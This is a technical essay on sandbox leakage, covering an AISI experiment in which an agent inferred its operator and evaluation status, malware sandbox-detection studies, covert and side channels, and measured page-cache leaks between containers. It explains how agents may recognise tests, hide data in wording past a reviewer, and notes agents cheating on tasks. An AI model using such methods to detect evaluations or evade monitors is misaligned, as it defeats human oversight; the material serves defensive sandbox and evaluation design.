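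Some findings took little inference, such as the operator's username, which was part of a name in the settings. Pignati's example of such a name contains a first name and a surname. The timeline took more inference because no single model name contains a chronology. AISI also says the agent concluded that it was in a sandboxed evaluation from the nature of its deployment and what it knew about AISI's work. That knowledge came from the model's training, so file permissions could not have withheld it.

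### Why reviewing one rule at a time misses combinations

People who write sandbox policies usually judge each rule separately, asking whether the software needs a file and whether the file contains anything sensitive. But a hostile program can combine everything it reads, so several rules together can expose information that no single rule exposes.

Suppose a program is trying to find out which of a million office workers is running it. A login name in a settings file fits 1 worker in 10,000, which leaves 100 candidates. The employer's name in a certificate fits 1 in 5,000, which leaves 200. A reviewer who accepts any fact that leaves at least 50 candidates would allow both reads. But if the two facts are independent, the expected number of other workers who match both is about:

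1,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/5,000 = 0.02

The program has almost certainly identified the person. In this example the surprisals of the two facts simply add up.

Two facts can also reveal more together than the sum of what they reveal separately. Suppose a company gives each of its 64 clients a random number, and a project folder's name contains only the number. The folder name doesn't reveal the client. A separate list matches numbers to clients, but doesn't reveal which client the project is for. A program that reads both learns the answer, which is worth log₂ 64, or 6 bits. In general, for a secret S and two facts X and Y:

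I(S; X, Y) = I(S; X) + I(S; Y | X)

The last term is what Y reveals about the secret to an observer who already knows X. Here it is 6 bits, although Y alone reveals nothing about the client's identity. This is compatible with the earlier finding that correlated settings carry less information in total, because that finding was about all the information in the settings, not just what they reveal about one secret.

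An ordinary hostile program can make the same connection if its author expected such a list and wrote code to use it, but a capable agent can make it without being told about the machine in advance. The same permission can therefore reveal more after an operator switches to a better model, even if the policy has not changed. Reviewing every combination of rules is impractical, because a policy with 40 rules has 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three.

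### Objections to the experiment

AISI told the agent to explore, so the experiment shows what an agent can find but not how often one would look without being asked. That limits its value as evidence about well-behaved agents doing ordinary work. The limitation matters less when there is an attacker, who could plant instructions to explore in a web page or file.

Agents have also found such information while doing other tasks. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) describes agents that had to play unfamiliar games. Early versions of the test setup exposed enough information for an agent to work out a game's real identity, and experiments revealed a clear case of unintended access. Redwood Research describes how OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated noticed one another through a shared package repository while looking for a way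 to cheat on a task.

AISI's post describes an experiment with one agent on one platform and gives no success rate, so it cannot show how often an agent would identify its operator elsewhere. AISI's platform may have been unusually revealing, since few companies have a thousand models whose names describe their research. The experiment does show that security specialists who were trying to hide their identity overlooked several sources of identifying information, one after another.

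The objection about naming is the strongest. Neutral names would have removed most of what the agent learnt about the organisation, the operator and the research timeline. They would have done much less to hide the cloud provider or the way AISI handles model requests. But researchers need descriptive names to tell a thousand models apart, and a certificate has to contain the server name that the software expects.

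An operator can keep the descriptive names and show the agent substitutes. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), a later report on the game-playing agents, describes a launcher that replaces each private task name with a random one. This removes the easiest inferences, but the report warns that a capable agent may still recognise a public task from what it observes while playing.

### How malware recognises an analysis machine

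Malware research has better measurements of what programs can infer by combining small facts. Security companies run suspicious programs in sandboxes to see what they do, and some malware behaves harmlessly if it recognises the sandbox. Early checks looked for traces of virtual machines. Yokoyama, Ishii and colleagues went further in *SandPrint* (2016), submitting a program that measured the system it ran on to malware-analysis services. They found 76 distinct sandboxes and trained a classifier to tell them from normal systems.

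*Spotless Sandboxes* (Miramirkhani, Appini and colleagues, 2017) showed that a program can recognize a sandbox by its lack of wear, even if the operator hides the traces of a virtual machine or uses a physical one. A machine that people use accumulates temporary files, event records and traces of removed software, while analysis services normally reset their machines after each run. On average, the browsers on users' machines had records of about 28,000 different web addresses, compared with about 14 in the sandboxes.

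The team measured more than 40 such signs on 270 users' Windows machines, 98 sandbox instances from 16 sources, and 22 fresh installations. They trained decision trees (sequences of yes-or-no tests) on part of the data and tested them on 49 other sandbox instances and 49 other users' machines. The trees classified 92.86% correctly. They misclassified two sandboxes as real machines and five real machines as sandboxes.

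This classifier didn't depend on any single sign. The team repeatedly removed the most useful remaining sign and retrained the classifier. Accuracy stayed above 90% after they removed 20 signs, and the method failed only when they removed the 30th of 33. A reviewer checking the signs one at a time could have hidden those 20 with little effect.

Mismatched signs could also reveal a sandbox. Judging by their installation dates, the sandboxes were older on average than the users' machines, but they showed much less use. Neither age nor light use is suspicious alone, but an old machine with almost no history is. Miramirkhani and colleagues built a statistical model that estimated a machine's age from its wear, and its average squared error was 0.75 for users' machines and 4.45 for sandboxes.

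The accuracy figure is probably somewhat too high for sandboxes that weren't in the classifier's training data. Fifty of the 98 instances came from one search engine's crawlers, so the random split would have put similar machines in both the training and test data. Windows and the sandboxes have also changed since 2017, so the figures are best treated as historical.

### Missing AI tools as a newer sign

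In a more recent study, *A Measurement Study of AI-Environment Realism Gaps in Malware-Analysis Sandboxes* (2026), Sui, Noureddine and colleagues looked for AI software on seven analysis platforms and on three Windows machines that had AI tools installed. In February 2026, they ran 450 checks drawn from 41 popular AI projects and a larger set of 4,150 checks from 253 projects. The checks needed no administrator rights, and most tested only whether a folder, setting or package existed, which is the same kind of information that path metadata reveals.

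Older checks for virtual machines no longer distinguished sandboxes from real machines well. Between 1.9% and 7.6% of the checks gave a positive result in the sandboxes, compared with an average of 9.1% on the real machines, partly because Windows 11 now turns on some virtualisation features by default. But 12 signs of AI software appeared only on the real machines, including settings folders for AI assistants, stores of downloaded models, and local model services.

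To test whether the software caused the difference, the team started with a clean Windows machine and added AI tools and packages in 214 steps. The share of positive results rose from 0.6% to 17.8% in the larger set, while it stayed between 5.1% and 5.5% for the virtual-machine checks. This establishes the cause, but the size of the rise is less informative because 719 of the 735 positive results at the end were for Python packages. Sui and colleagues had found these to be the weakest kind of evidence because some sandboxes have them too.

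At the start of the installation test, the clean machine was real but looked like a sandbox because it had none of the 12 signs. Malware that relied on these signs would therefore avoid many ordinary victims who don't use such tools. Sui and colleagues used only three reference machines, all with the same hardware, and do not claim that malware already makes these checks.

They also tried faking signs of use on the clean machine. When they faked every missing sign, about 40% of the checks came back positive. None of the genuine reference machines had exceeded 10%, so the faked machine was unusual. Simple tests of whether the contents made sense exposed four of five faked signs as false or incomplete, and the fifth was a genuine leftover from the earlier installations. Maintaining a convincing set of working tools takes continuing effort, unlike creating an empty folder, which takes seconds.

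### From malware to tests of AI agents

In *Evasive Intelligence*, Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues (2026) apply these lessons to the evaluation of AI agents. They argue that if a system can observe the conditions of a test, those conditions become part of its input and may change its behaviour, though they do not claim that agents are malware. Malware usually looks for technical signs of a sandbox, while an agent can also consider whether its actions have real consequences.

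The paper presents no new measurements, but it recommends that evaluators list everything an agent can observe, run the same task in several versions of the environment, and report the worst result. It also recommends letting the agent use realistic services while blocking irreversible effects, and repeating the tests at unpredictable times after release. Aonzo and colleagues further advise treating attempts to examine the environment as a warning sign. This advice is hard to apply to incidental permissions because ordinary programs read many of the same files when they start, so a long series of unrelated reads is better evidence than any single read.

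In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) measured how well models recognise a test, and distinguished suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment. They collected records of AISI staff using Claude Code for real work, had a language model summarise the tasks, and ran the same tasks in a simulated version of Claude Code. Then they showed models a real record and a simulated one and asked which was more likely to be a test.

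The best model chose correctly 62% of the time, and most did worse than the 50% expected from chance. A guess that is right 62% of the time provides only 1 − H(0.62), or about 0.04 bits, of the 1 bit needed to know the answer. By the same measure, the wear-and-tear classifier provided about 0.6 bits. But when the simulated tasks gave an agent unusual opportunities to sabotage safety research, all the models rated the simulated runs as more test-like than real ones, even though the environment was realistic.

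These results apply only partly to sandbox design. A language model simulated the tool replies, so the agent, unlike OpenClaw, had no real machine to examine. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones may be better at noticing small differences.

Evidence that recognising a test changes behaviour is mixed. *SayDo* (2026) examined the visible reasoning of robot-controlling models given hazardous tasks. It found suspicion of a test in 19% of single-turn episodes and 6% of episodes in which the model acted repeatedly and saw the results. Most of the suspicion came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. Suspicion may not have caused this difference, since the more obvious tests may also have been easier to refuse. In one episode, a model noted that it was probably in a simulated test and performed the hazardous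 action anyway. *Propensity Inference* (2026) found no strong evidence on whether suspicion affects unsanctioned behaviour.

### When an empty environment reveals a test

AISI warns that removing every detail the task does not need, the obvious response to OpenClaw's discoveries, may not prevent an agent from recognising a test, because the emptiness can itself be a sign of one. Sui's clean machine likewise resembled a sandbox because it contained so little.

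As with a neutral time zone, how much emptiness reveals depends on how common it is elsewhere. Suppose an agent initially thinks there is a 10% chance that it is in a test. If 90% of tests have a bare environment but only 5% of real jobs do, finding a bare environment raises the probability to:

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 67%

If 60% of real jobs also ran in bare environments, the probability of a test would rise only to about 14%. On a personal laptop, an empty environment is therefore a strong sign of a test, but it is a weaker sign in a cloud service that starts every job in a fresh container. A company that runs both the tests and the real service can make the two harder to tell apart by giving them the same minimal environment, without adding false details.

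Removing permissions can also cause failures that reveal a test. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) reproduced the conditions of the incident with OpenAI's agents, and one agent treated a broken service as evidence that somebody had constructed its task. A sandbox that denies an incidental permission may give an agent the same kind of clue by breaking a program in a way that rarely happens on a working machine.

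The alternative is to fill the environment with plausible detail. Miramirkhani and colleagues suggest two ways to do this for malware analysis. An operator can simulate years of use on a fresh machine, but it is unclear whether the result would be realistic enough. The operator can instead copy a machine that somebody has used, which provides consistent detail but exposes that person's private information. It is difficult to remove that information and keep the history convincing, and the copy becomes less plausible as it ages.

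## Side channels, covert channels and how much they carry

Most of the leaks described so far pass information from the host or its user to one confined program. Programs that share a machine can also leak information to each other, by accident or on purpose. Computer scientists have studied how to find and measure such leaks since the 1970s, and their methods also help judge incidental permissions.

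### Whether the sender cooperates

A covert channel lets two cooperating parties communicate through something that isn't meant for communication. A side channel lets an observer learn something that a victim does not mean to reveal, from the effects of the victim's activity. The keystroke attack through process status files used a side channel, because the person typing did not intend to send anything. The same files would serve as a covert channel if a confined program changed its own figures in them to send a partner a message.

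Cooperation makes a channel faster, because the sender can choose the signals the receiver can most easily tell apart. *Time Protection* (2018), a paper on operating-system design, therefore treats collusion as the worst case for a channel's rate. According to *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (2022), a system that stops deliberate leaks through a mechanism also stops side channels that use the same mechanism. The reverse doesn't hold, because a willing sender may be able to leak data much faster than an unwitting victim does.

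Side channels can do harm that covert channels can't, because a side channel can reveal a secret that no hostile program had permission to read. The sender in a covert channel can only pass on what it has already read, so keeping a file from a confined program also keeps the file's contents out of any message the program sends.

A covert channel also matters only if the policy blocks the ordinary ways of sending data out. Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, written for the US National Computer Security Center, considers covert channels irrelevant on systems where users decide who may read their files, because a hostile program running for a user can release that user's data through normal requests. A coding agent with open network access doesn't need a covert channel either, since it can upload what it has read. Covert channels do matter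 for designs like Wang and Zheng's, which keep the stage that reads private data off the network.

### Lampson's classes and remedies

Lampson divided leaks from a confined service into three classes, and used "covert" more narrowly than people do now. The last column of the table follows the later usage, which Millen describes in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* (1999).

| Lampson's class | What carries the information | Lampson's example | Later name |
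|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Anything the system stores that the service can change and an outsider can read | A temporary file, a file lock | Covert storage channel |
| Legitimate | Something the service is supposed to send | The bill | Information hiding |
| Covert | Something not intended to transfer information at all | The load on the machine | Covert timing channel |

The file-lock example shows that a program can send information even if it only has permission to read. Some systems prevent anyone from writing to a file while another program has it open for reading. If the service's owner can write to a file that the service may only read, the owner can try to write to it and learn whether the service has it open. The service can therefore signal yes or no by opening or closing the file. Lampson proposed that the system give the service a private copy as soon as someone else tried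 to write, so that the writer would notice nothing.

In the system-load example, the service varies how much it computes and how often it uses the disk, and another program detects the machine speeding up or slowing down. Other software also affects the speed, so the signal is noisy. Lampson pointed out that suitable coding can still get the message through as long as the effect is not zero. A recollection on Multicians, a website about the Multics operating system, gives the broader conclusion that any resource programs share dynamically is a channel.

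Lampson proposed to block legitimate and covert channels by masking, in which the customer determines everything the service puts into them. The customer would calculate the bill from the service's published rates, as companies do with purchase orders, and the service could refuse the job. The operating system would have to make the service's visible effect on the machine's load match what the customer specified, perhaps by slowing the service down or adding needless disk accesses. Lampson expected this to take a lot of resources and suggested limiting the channel's capacity as a less demanding alternative for customers who can accept some leakage.

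*AgenticOS* (2026), a proposed operating system for AI agents, makes the same compromise. An agent could signal through the timing of its requests, the length of its outputs, whether it makes a call, or its choice between acceptable phrasings. The design groups requests into fixed time windows, pads outputs to fixed sizes and, for sensitive work, requires outputs to follow a template. These measures are meant to make the remaining channels slow and easy to monitor, since they cannot be removed completely.

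An agent can leak data through its choice of phrasing, much as the service in Lampson's example could leak a customer's data through the bill it sent. If the agent can word a report in 16 equally acceptable ways, its choice carries log₂ 16, or 4 bits. At that rate, 64 reports could carry a 256-bit encryption key without any of them looking wrong. A template that leaves only one free yes-or-no field would reduce this to 1 bit per report.

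### Storage channels and timing channels

In *A Comment on the Confinement Problem*, Lipner (1975) argued that a system can prevent leaks through storage by applying a formal security policy to everything a program can write. To prevent leaks through time, it would have to show each program a virtual clock that depends only on that program's own activity. Even then, users would still have a sense of time from outside the machine. Purdue University's *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels* summarises Lipner's conclusion that systems can close storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but that closing the rest imposes a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty" and may be impossible on shared hardware.

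In 1983, Kemmerer drew the line differently, calling a channel overt if it uses objects meant to hold data, such as files, and covert if it uses anything else, such as a lock or a flag showing that a device is busy (Crowell, Ng and colleagues, 2013, *The Confinement Problem*). Under this definition, Lampson's file lock became a covert channel, and covert channels now included both storage and timing channels.

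Wray (1992) then questioned whether storage and timing channels are distinct categories, and discussed channels that do not clearly belong to either. One well-known case is a disk's moving arm. One program's requests leave the arm in a position that stores information, but a second program can detect that position only through how the disk handles the second program's requests. Millen joked that this was a timing channel with a storage exploitation, or perhaps the reverse. Gligor had already written that the two kinds of channel do not differ fundamentally in theory, because replacing a shared signal with a shared clock turns a storage channel into a timing channel.

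*Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) classifies channels by what the receiver observes. In a storage channel, the receiver gets different answers that all take the same time. In a timing channel, it always gets the same answer but after different delays. A mixed channel varies both the answer and the delay.

This version is the most useful for sandboxes, because it concerns what a program can see and also applies when the sender is an unwitting victim. Under it, the different errors that some filters return for real and missing files are a storage channel, while the iPhones' slower answers for existing files were a timing channel. A developer who makes all the answers identical therefore still has to check how long they take.

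### Finding channels with a matrix

Kemmerer's shared resource matrix is a method for finding channels of both kinds. An analyst lists the attributes that programs share and the operations that programs can cause, then marks whether each operation reads (R) or modifies (M) each attribute. Suppose a simple system has one shared disk and displays a warning when the disk is nearly full:

| Shared attribute | Save data | Refresh the warning | Check the warning |
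|---|---|---|---|
| Free space | R, M | R | R (indirect) |
| Warning | – | M | R |

The system sets the warning according to the free space, so a program that checks the warning learns something about the space without reading it directly. The analyst adds an indirect R for this, and repeats the process until there are no more indirect Rs to add.

The row for free space now has an M under an operation the confined program can perform and an R under one an outside program can perform, so it is a potential channel. The analyst can dismiss it if the policy already lets the confined program send data to the outside one, if sender and receiver are the same program, or if the information is useless. Otherwise, the analyst looks for a realistic way to use it. A timing channel also requires the two programs to share a time reference.

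An incidental permission often supplies the R in such a table. A language runtime that can read the host's free memory, for example, can observe an attribute that every running program modifies. ProcHarvester in effect found such entries by experiment, triggering events and recording which status files changed.

A matrix is only as complete as the description the analyst starts from. Gligor compared a matrix built from the manuals of Xenix, a version of Unix, with an automated analysis of the source code. The matrix lacked about half of the relevant operations for one of three variables and about a third for another. According to Millen, people liked the method because they could apply it using only a summary of commands, although nobody recommended this.

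More thorough methods have taken a lot of work or raised many false alarms. One analysis of the source code of Secure Xenix took two programmer-years. An automated tool that traced information through the specification of SCOMP, a secure system from Honeywell, flagged 68 flows, of which only 14 caused covert channels. Analysing a modern Linux system would mean considering hundreds of system calls and far more status values.

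### Capacity

Once an analyst has found a channel, the next question is how fast it is. Channel capacity is the highest rate, in bits per second, at which a channel can carry information reliably. If a channel sends R zeros and ones per second and each arrives wrong with probability e, its capacity is:

C = R(1 − H(e))

Here H is the binary entropy. Each symbol could carry 1 bit if the receiver could trust it completely, and H(e) is the uncertainty that errors add. With 1,000 symbols per second and a 10% error rate:

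C = 1,000 × (1 − 0.469) ≈ 531 bits per second

About 900 symbols arrive correctly each second, but the receiver can't identify which 100 are wrong. The sender has to use almost half of the channel for redundancy so that the receiver can correct the errors.

Noise can slow a channel greatly without closing it. At the same 1,000 symbols per second, a 25% error rate leaves 189 bits per second, 40% leaves 29, and 49% leaves about 0.3. The capacity reaches zero only at 50%, when the receiver can do no better than guess. This is why Lampson thought that even a tiny effect on the machine's speed could carry a message.

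The formula assumes that errors are independent, that they affect zeros and ones equally, and that every symbol takes the same time. *Understanding and Mitigating Covert Channel and Side Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) studies leaks that defences for memory chips can introduce, and still applies the formula to covert channels between processes. When symbols take different times, Moskowitz and Kang divide the information carried per symbol by the average time per symbol and find the sender's best strategy. A designer can therefore lower capacity by adding errors or delay, though either may also affect honest users.

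Moskowitz and Kang analyze a database that accepts an update only if every user with a copy approves it. A user with secret data can signal a one by rejecting the update and a zero by approving it. The system could obscure the signal by making other users reject updates at random. In their model with 13 other users, a 10% chance of random rejection lowers the channel's capacity from 1 bit per attempt to about 0.15. But if everyone rejects updates at that rate, an honest user needs almost five attempts on average to make one change.

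### The Orange Book thresholds

In the 1980s, the US Department of Defense published criteria for evaluating secure computers, known as the Orange Book. Its chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* gives three thresholds for systems that hold data at several levels of secrecy:

- More than 100 bits per second is "high". Many terminals ran at about this rate, and it seemed wrong to call a system secure if it could leak as fast as a terminal normally displays text.
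- Less than 1 bit per second is acceptable in most settings, because slowing channels that are built deeply into a system can be very expensive.
- Above 0.1 bits per second, the system should be able to record use of the channel wherever possible.

These thresholds come from the speed of old equipment and the cost of repairs, and do not consider what an attacker might want to send. Comparing a short secret with a longer document shows the difference:

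| Rate (bits per second) | Time to leak a 256-bit key | Time to leak a 1-megabyte document |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 43 minutes | 2.5 years |
| 1 | 256 seconds | 93 days |
| 100 | 2.56 seconds | 22 hours |

The fastest channel the guideline accepts would take about three months to leak the document but just over four minutes to leak the key. If the key decrypts the document and the attacker already has an encrypted copy, leaking the key is enough to reveal the document. The thresholds therefore protect reasonably well against bulk copying but offer almost no protection for keys and passwords. Millen made the same point with a 512-bit key, and added that hardware channels of thousands of bits per second were by then nearly unavoidable.

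The thresholds also apply to each channel separately. Ten channels that each carry 0.9 bits per second would all be acceptable, but a sender that could use them in parallel could send 9 bits per second. Gligor notes that the Orange Book neither requires nor recommends considering such combinations. To find the rate of a single channel, evaluators assume no noise and that only the sender and receiver are running, so the result is a maximum that real use may not reach.

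Millen stresses that the thresholds were only guidelines. There was little public evidence of how often anyone used covert channels. When someone at a workshop asked whether malicious parties had tried to exploit them, the security researcher Bob Morris reportedly answered "Yes", but Millen gives no example.

### Short messages

Moskowitz and Kang object that capacity can badly misjudge a short message. They describe a noiseless channel that becomes slower each time somebody uses it. The first bit takes 1 tick of the clock, the second takes 2, the third 4, and so on. Sending n bits takes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the long-run rate is:

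C = lim n / (2ⁿ − 1) = 0, as n grows without limit

This channel has zero capacity, so by that measure it is perfectly safe, but it can send 4 bits without error in 15 ticks. Another of their examples also has zero capacity, though it carries 100 bits in the first tick and only noise afterwards.

They propose a "small message criterion", which specifies how long a message a system may leak, in how much time and with what accuracy. An operator might decide, for example, that nobody should be able to send 10 bits within an hour with 90% accuracy. The criterion supplements capacity, which they consider adequate for long files sent over long periods.

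Defenders of capacity can reply that both examples depend on channels that change with use. If a channel with capacity C behaves the same way every time and earlier symbols do not affect later ones, it conveys at most C × t bits on average in t seconds, however short the message. A sandbox that runs for one minute with a channel of 1 bit per second can therefore leak at most 60 bits on average. Capacity may even overstate the leak, since a short message leaves little room to correct errors.

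Gligor had partly anticipated the objection. His guide describes transient channels, which transfer a fixed amount of data and then stop, and says that analysts must consider them if the amount is large. But a small amount can matter too, and no general rule can determine which short messages are dangerous. Moskowitz and Kang let the operator choose the numbers in their criterion.

The objection applies especially to incidental permissions, because many of them reveal a fixed fact. For example, a program gets all 122 random bits of Linux's startup identifier the first time it reads it, and nothing new from later readings. The long-run rate is therefore close to zero, even though one reading is enough to single out the machine. An operator should count total bits for facts that a program needs to read only once, and use rates for counters and other values that keep changing.

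### Noninterference

Noninterference is a stricter requirement than a limit on capacity because it allows no leakage. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines one group of users as not interfering with another if nothing the first group does with the commands it can give affects what the second group can see.

Let H be a program that knows a secret and L a program that must not learn it. Let w be any sequence of actions by the two programs that ends with an action by L, and let out(w) be what L sees in response to that last action. H does not interfere with L if, for every such sequence:

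out(w) = out(w with all of H's actions removed)

In other words, L gets the same answer as it would if H had never done anything. Goguen and Meseguer give the example of a file that did not exist when the system started. If the commands that create, change or delete it do not interfere with a user, the system will always report to that user that the file doesn't exist, whatever other users have done. This is stricter than hiding the file's contents, since it also hides the file's existence.

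A system can violate noninterference even when its leaks are small enough to meet a capacity limit. Many systems number new processes in order, so L's next process gets a higher number if H has just started one. Gligor reports that assigning unused numbers at random reduces this channel to a negligible rate with almost no overhead. But L still can't receive a number that H is using, so H's actions have a tiny effect on what L sees. An evaluator using the Orange Book would accept this effect, even though it violates strict noninterference.

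If noninterference holds, H cannot send L even one bit, so the objection about short messages does not arise. Proving it directly would mean checking every possible sequence of actions. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, gives a version of a theorem by Goguen and Meseguer that requires checking only single actions. The analyst groups together the states of the system that look the same to L and then proves three things:

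- L gets the same response to an action in any two states that look the same to it.
- If two states look the same to L, they still do after the same action in both.
- An action by H never changes how the state looks to L.

Comparing two runs of the system from the same starting state, one with H's actions and one without, shows why this is enough. Each action by H leaves L's view unchanged, and each action by L has the same result in both runs, so L's views stay identical however long the sequence is.

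Gligor considered this method impractical to apply by hand to large systems. It has since worked on seL4, a small, formally verified kernel. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) reports that proofs show seL4 does not leak information through storage channels.

### What noninterference leaves out

A proof of noninterference covers only the observations that its model includes. The model used to verify seL4 did not include time, as *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) acknowledges, so the proofs could not rule out timing channels. L could receive the same answers whatever H did and still learn something from how long they took. In 2018, *Time Protection* judged that the formal methods of the day could not provide a complete proof against timing channels for any substantial system. The 2019 and 2023 papers work towards such proofs for kernels that partition time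 between programs. A model may also omit other observations, such as temperature and power use.

The basic definition of noninterference also compares runs that begin in the same state, so it covers only what H does after the start. If the user chose the machine's time zone a year ago and the model includes that setting in the starting state, L can read it without violating noninterference. To cover such facts, an analyst has to model the user's choice as an action by H. Otherwise, a system could satisfy the definition and still reveal much of what incidental permissions expose.

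Goguen and Meseguer explicitly exclude from their model any information that users get from outside the system and anything users can infer by combining facts they are allowed to know. Both exclusions apply when an AI agent recognises its operator by combining several permitted files with knowledge from its training.

Finally, most useful systems need some information to flow. Rushby considers policies under which secret data may reach an outside network only through an encryption device, or may move to a lower level of secrecy only through a trusted component that checks it. Goguen and Meseguer's first method for handling such policies was wrong, and Rushby argues that a later theorem by Haigh and Young was too. Rushby's own computer-checked theorem covers these cases, but it establishes only that information takes the permitted route. Specifying what the component in the middle may let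 through is a separate problem. If an operator places a reviewer between an agent that reads private files and one with network access, the operator can use the theorem to prove that everything passes through the reviewer, but not that the reviewer will notice a message hidden in the wording.

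## Measured leaks through shared files, caches and kernel state

Ordinary operating systems don't come close to noninterference. Researchers have built working channels between programs on Linux and Windows and measured their speed. Some of the fastest need only permission to read a system library, which almost every sandbox grants.

### The page cache and layered images

Disks are slow, so the kernel keeps the contents of recently used files in spare memory. This page cache is divided into 4-kilobyte pages, and all programs that read a file share one copy of each page. In *Eviction Notice*, a 2026 conference paper, Neela, Juffinger and colleagues timed a read at about 0.9 microseconds when the page was in the cache and 47 microseconds when it was not. By timing a read, a program can therefore tell whether any program has read that page recently.

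Permission to read shared libraries is a typical incidental permission. A library's contents are the same on every machine with that version, so a reviewer has little reason to refuse it. But other programs' activity affects which of the library's pages are in memory. Two programs that are allowed to read the same library can therefore signal to each other, and one can observe parts of the other's activity.

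Containers usually share files this way too. A container image is a stack of read-only layers, such as a Linux distribution with a database on top. Each container started from the image gets a private layer for its own changes and shares the read-only layers with the others, which saves disk space and memory. Each container has its own view of the file tree, but the unchanged files are the same files on the host, with one copy in the page cache.

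*Page Cache Attacks* (Gruss, Kraft and colleagues, 2019) described the first practical attack on the page cache. Linux and Windows each had a system call that reported which pages were in memory, so the attack needed no timing measurements. On Linux, two processes that shared only read-only files exchanged about 56,000 bits (7.04 kilobytes) per second, with fewer than 0.00003% of the bits wrong. On Windows 10, the rate was about 800,000 bits per second on one machine and 2.2 million on another.

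The team then put the Linux sender and receiver in separate Firejail sandboxes, which blocked all network traffic and outgoing communication between processes and allowed read-only access to the file system. The rate did not change. If an operator used two such sandboxes to separate an agent's private-data stage from its network stage, as Wang and Zheng describe, the first stage could pass an encryption key to the second in under a second.

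The same leak also worked without a cooperating sender. Gruss and colleagues timed keystrokes in a password window and detected when the window opened. They also attacked phpMyFAQ, a web application that generated temporary passwords from the time of day. In 85% of runs, the real password was among about 4,000 candidates, or roughly 12 bits of uncertainty. The application's developers fixed the password generation.

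In another test, a program without network access sent data to a different computer. A web server on the program's machine offered a large public file. The program controlled whether the file was in memory, and the other computer could detect this from how quickly the file arrived. The channel carried 7.7 bits per second at 0.2% error from a machine with a hard disk, and 3.1 bits per second at 0.35% error from one with a solid-state drive. Even at the slower rate, the program could send a 256-bit key in under a minute and a half. The two computers were only two to four network hops apart, and the added delay of a longer route might have slowed the channel.

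### Why the fixes did not last

Gruss and colleagues checked whether ordinary software needed the Linux call mincore. A user worked for five hours with office software, a compiler, browsers and a music player, and no program used the call, so restricting it would break little. Since version 5.2 (2019), Linux has reported other programs' effects on a file's pages only to administrators and to programs that may modify the file. Microsoft agreed to restrict the Windows call in an update to Windows 10 and to stop it from revealing how many processes were using a page.

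Linux 6.5 then reopened the leak by introducing cachestat, a faster call with much the same purpose. Neela and colleagues used it to send about 302,000 bits per second between two processes, with an error rate below 0.0003%. On five other machines the rate ranged from 254,000 to 585,000 bits per second. The new method could remove a page from the cache in 0.8 microseconds, compared with 149 milliseconds in 2019, but the channel was only about five times faster because the 2019 version already sent many bits at a time. The shorter delay matters more for spying on a victim, since the attacker can detect an event almost as soon as it happens.

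The kernel developers restricted cachestat in February 2025 (CVE-2025-21691), and Docker's default seccomp policy also blocks it. But in January 2026, SecurityWeek's *Old Attack, New Speed* reported that the cachestat flaw was the only one of the team's findings that Linux developers had fixed, and that the attack techniques still worked on current kernels. Another system call is designed to reveal whether a page is in memory, and a program can always time an ordinary read to infer this.

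Neela and colleagues found that the three calls reach this information through separate parts of the kernel, so no single check would cover them all. They suggest removing ordinary programs' ability to ask the kernel to drop a file from the cache, which they think most personal computers don't need. Removing it would block the three fastest of their five techniques. The other two, which carried about 10,000 bits per second in their tests, fill memory until the kernel discards the page. This is hard to forbid because ordinary programs also fill memory.

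### Page cache leaks between containers

In *Union Buster*, Boskov, Radami and colleagues (2022) used shared image layers to spy on one container from another and to send data between them. They report that their attacks worked even on the most recently patched kernels, three years after the mincore fix. This is probably because a container may change its own copy of an image file, which satisfies the kernel's check for permission to modify the file even though the page in memory is shared. They proposed partial mitigations and argued that clouds with many customers need a different page cache design.

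Neela and colleagues confirmed in a small test that the leak between containers remained. One Docker container used only the timing of operations that Docker's default policy allows, and it detected all five times that another container started a command shell.

A study from July 2026 tested stronger forms of isolation. Abudraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage*, included gVisor, a sandbox from Google that handles most of a container's system calls itself instead of passing them to the host's kernel. They assumed that the attacker could not ask which pages were in memory and had to time ordinary reads. On a desktop computer with a hard disk, they measured these rates between two isolated programs:

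| Isolation | Bits per second | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Docker | 478 | 0% |
| gVisor, using hardware virtualisation | 357 | 0.06% |
| gVisor, using software only | 291 | 1.96% |

These rates are hundreds of times lower than those between ordinary processes, partly because the test sent one bit at a time. At these rates, sending a 256-bit key would still take about a second. gVisor greatly reduces how much of the host's kernel a program can attack, but containers started from the same image still read the same files on the host.

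The team also tried to identify users' actions on a website that ran WordPress, a publishing system, with a MySQL database. The attacker observed which parts of the database program were in memory after one of six actions, such as logging in or publishing a post. With gVisor in software mode, it identified the action 97.7% of the time. With hardware virtualisation, accuracy fell to 49.7%, compared with 16.7% for guessing. In this mode, the attacker always recognised logging out and publishing a post but never recognised adding a user.

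The test conditions favoured the attacker. The researchers emptied the cache and restarted containers for each trial, and only one action took place before each measurement. The program that emptied the cache also ran in an ordinary Docker container, even when the rest of the test used gVisor. An attacker confined entirely to gVisor might do worse.

### Virtual machines and the storage beneath them

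A virtual machine's kernel keeps its own page cache, but the machine's disk is often a large file on the host. If the host caches that file, two virtual machines that use the same base file can share its cached pages, even though neither can access the other's files.

Abudraham and colleagues tested this with Kata Containers, which runs each container inside a small virtual machine. They measured how long one virtual machine took to read a page, with and without a recent read of the same page by another. The ratio of the two averages shows whether the first machine can detect the second:

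R = average time without the other machine's read / average time after it

A ratio near 1 means that the other machine's read made no visible difference.

| Storage beneath the virtual machines | R |
|---|---|
| File on the host, with host caching | 1.70 to 2.84 |
| File on the host, bypassing the host's cache | 0.79 to 1.03 |
| Dedicated storage device | 0.89 to 1.03 |

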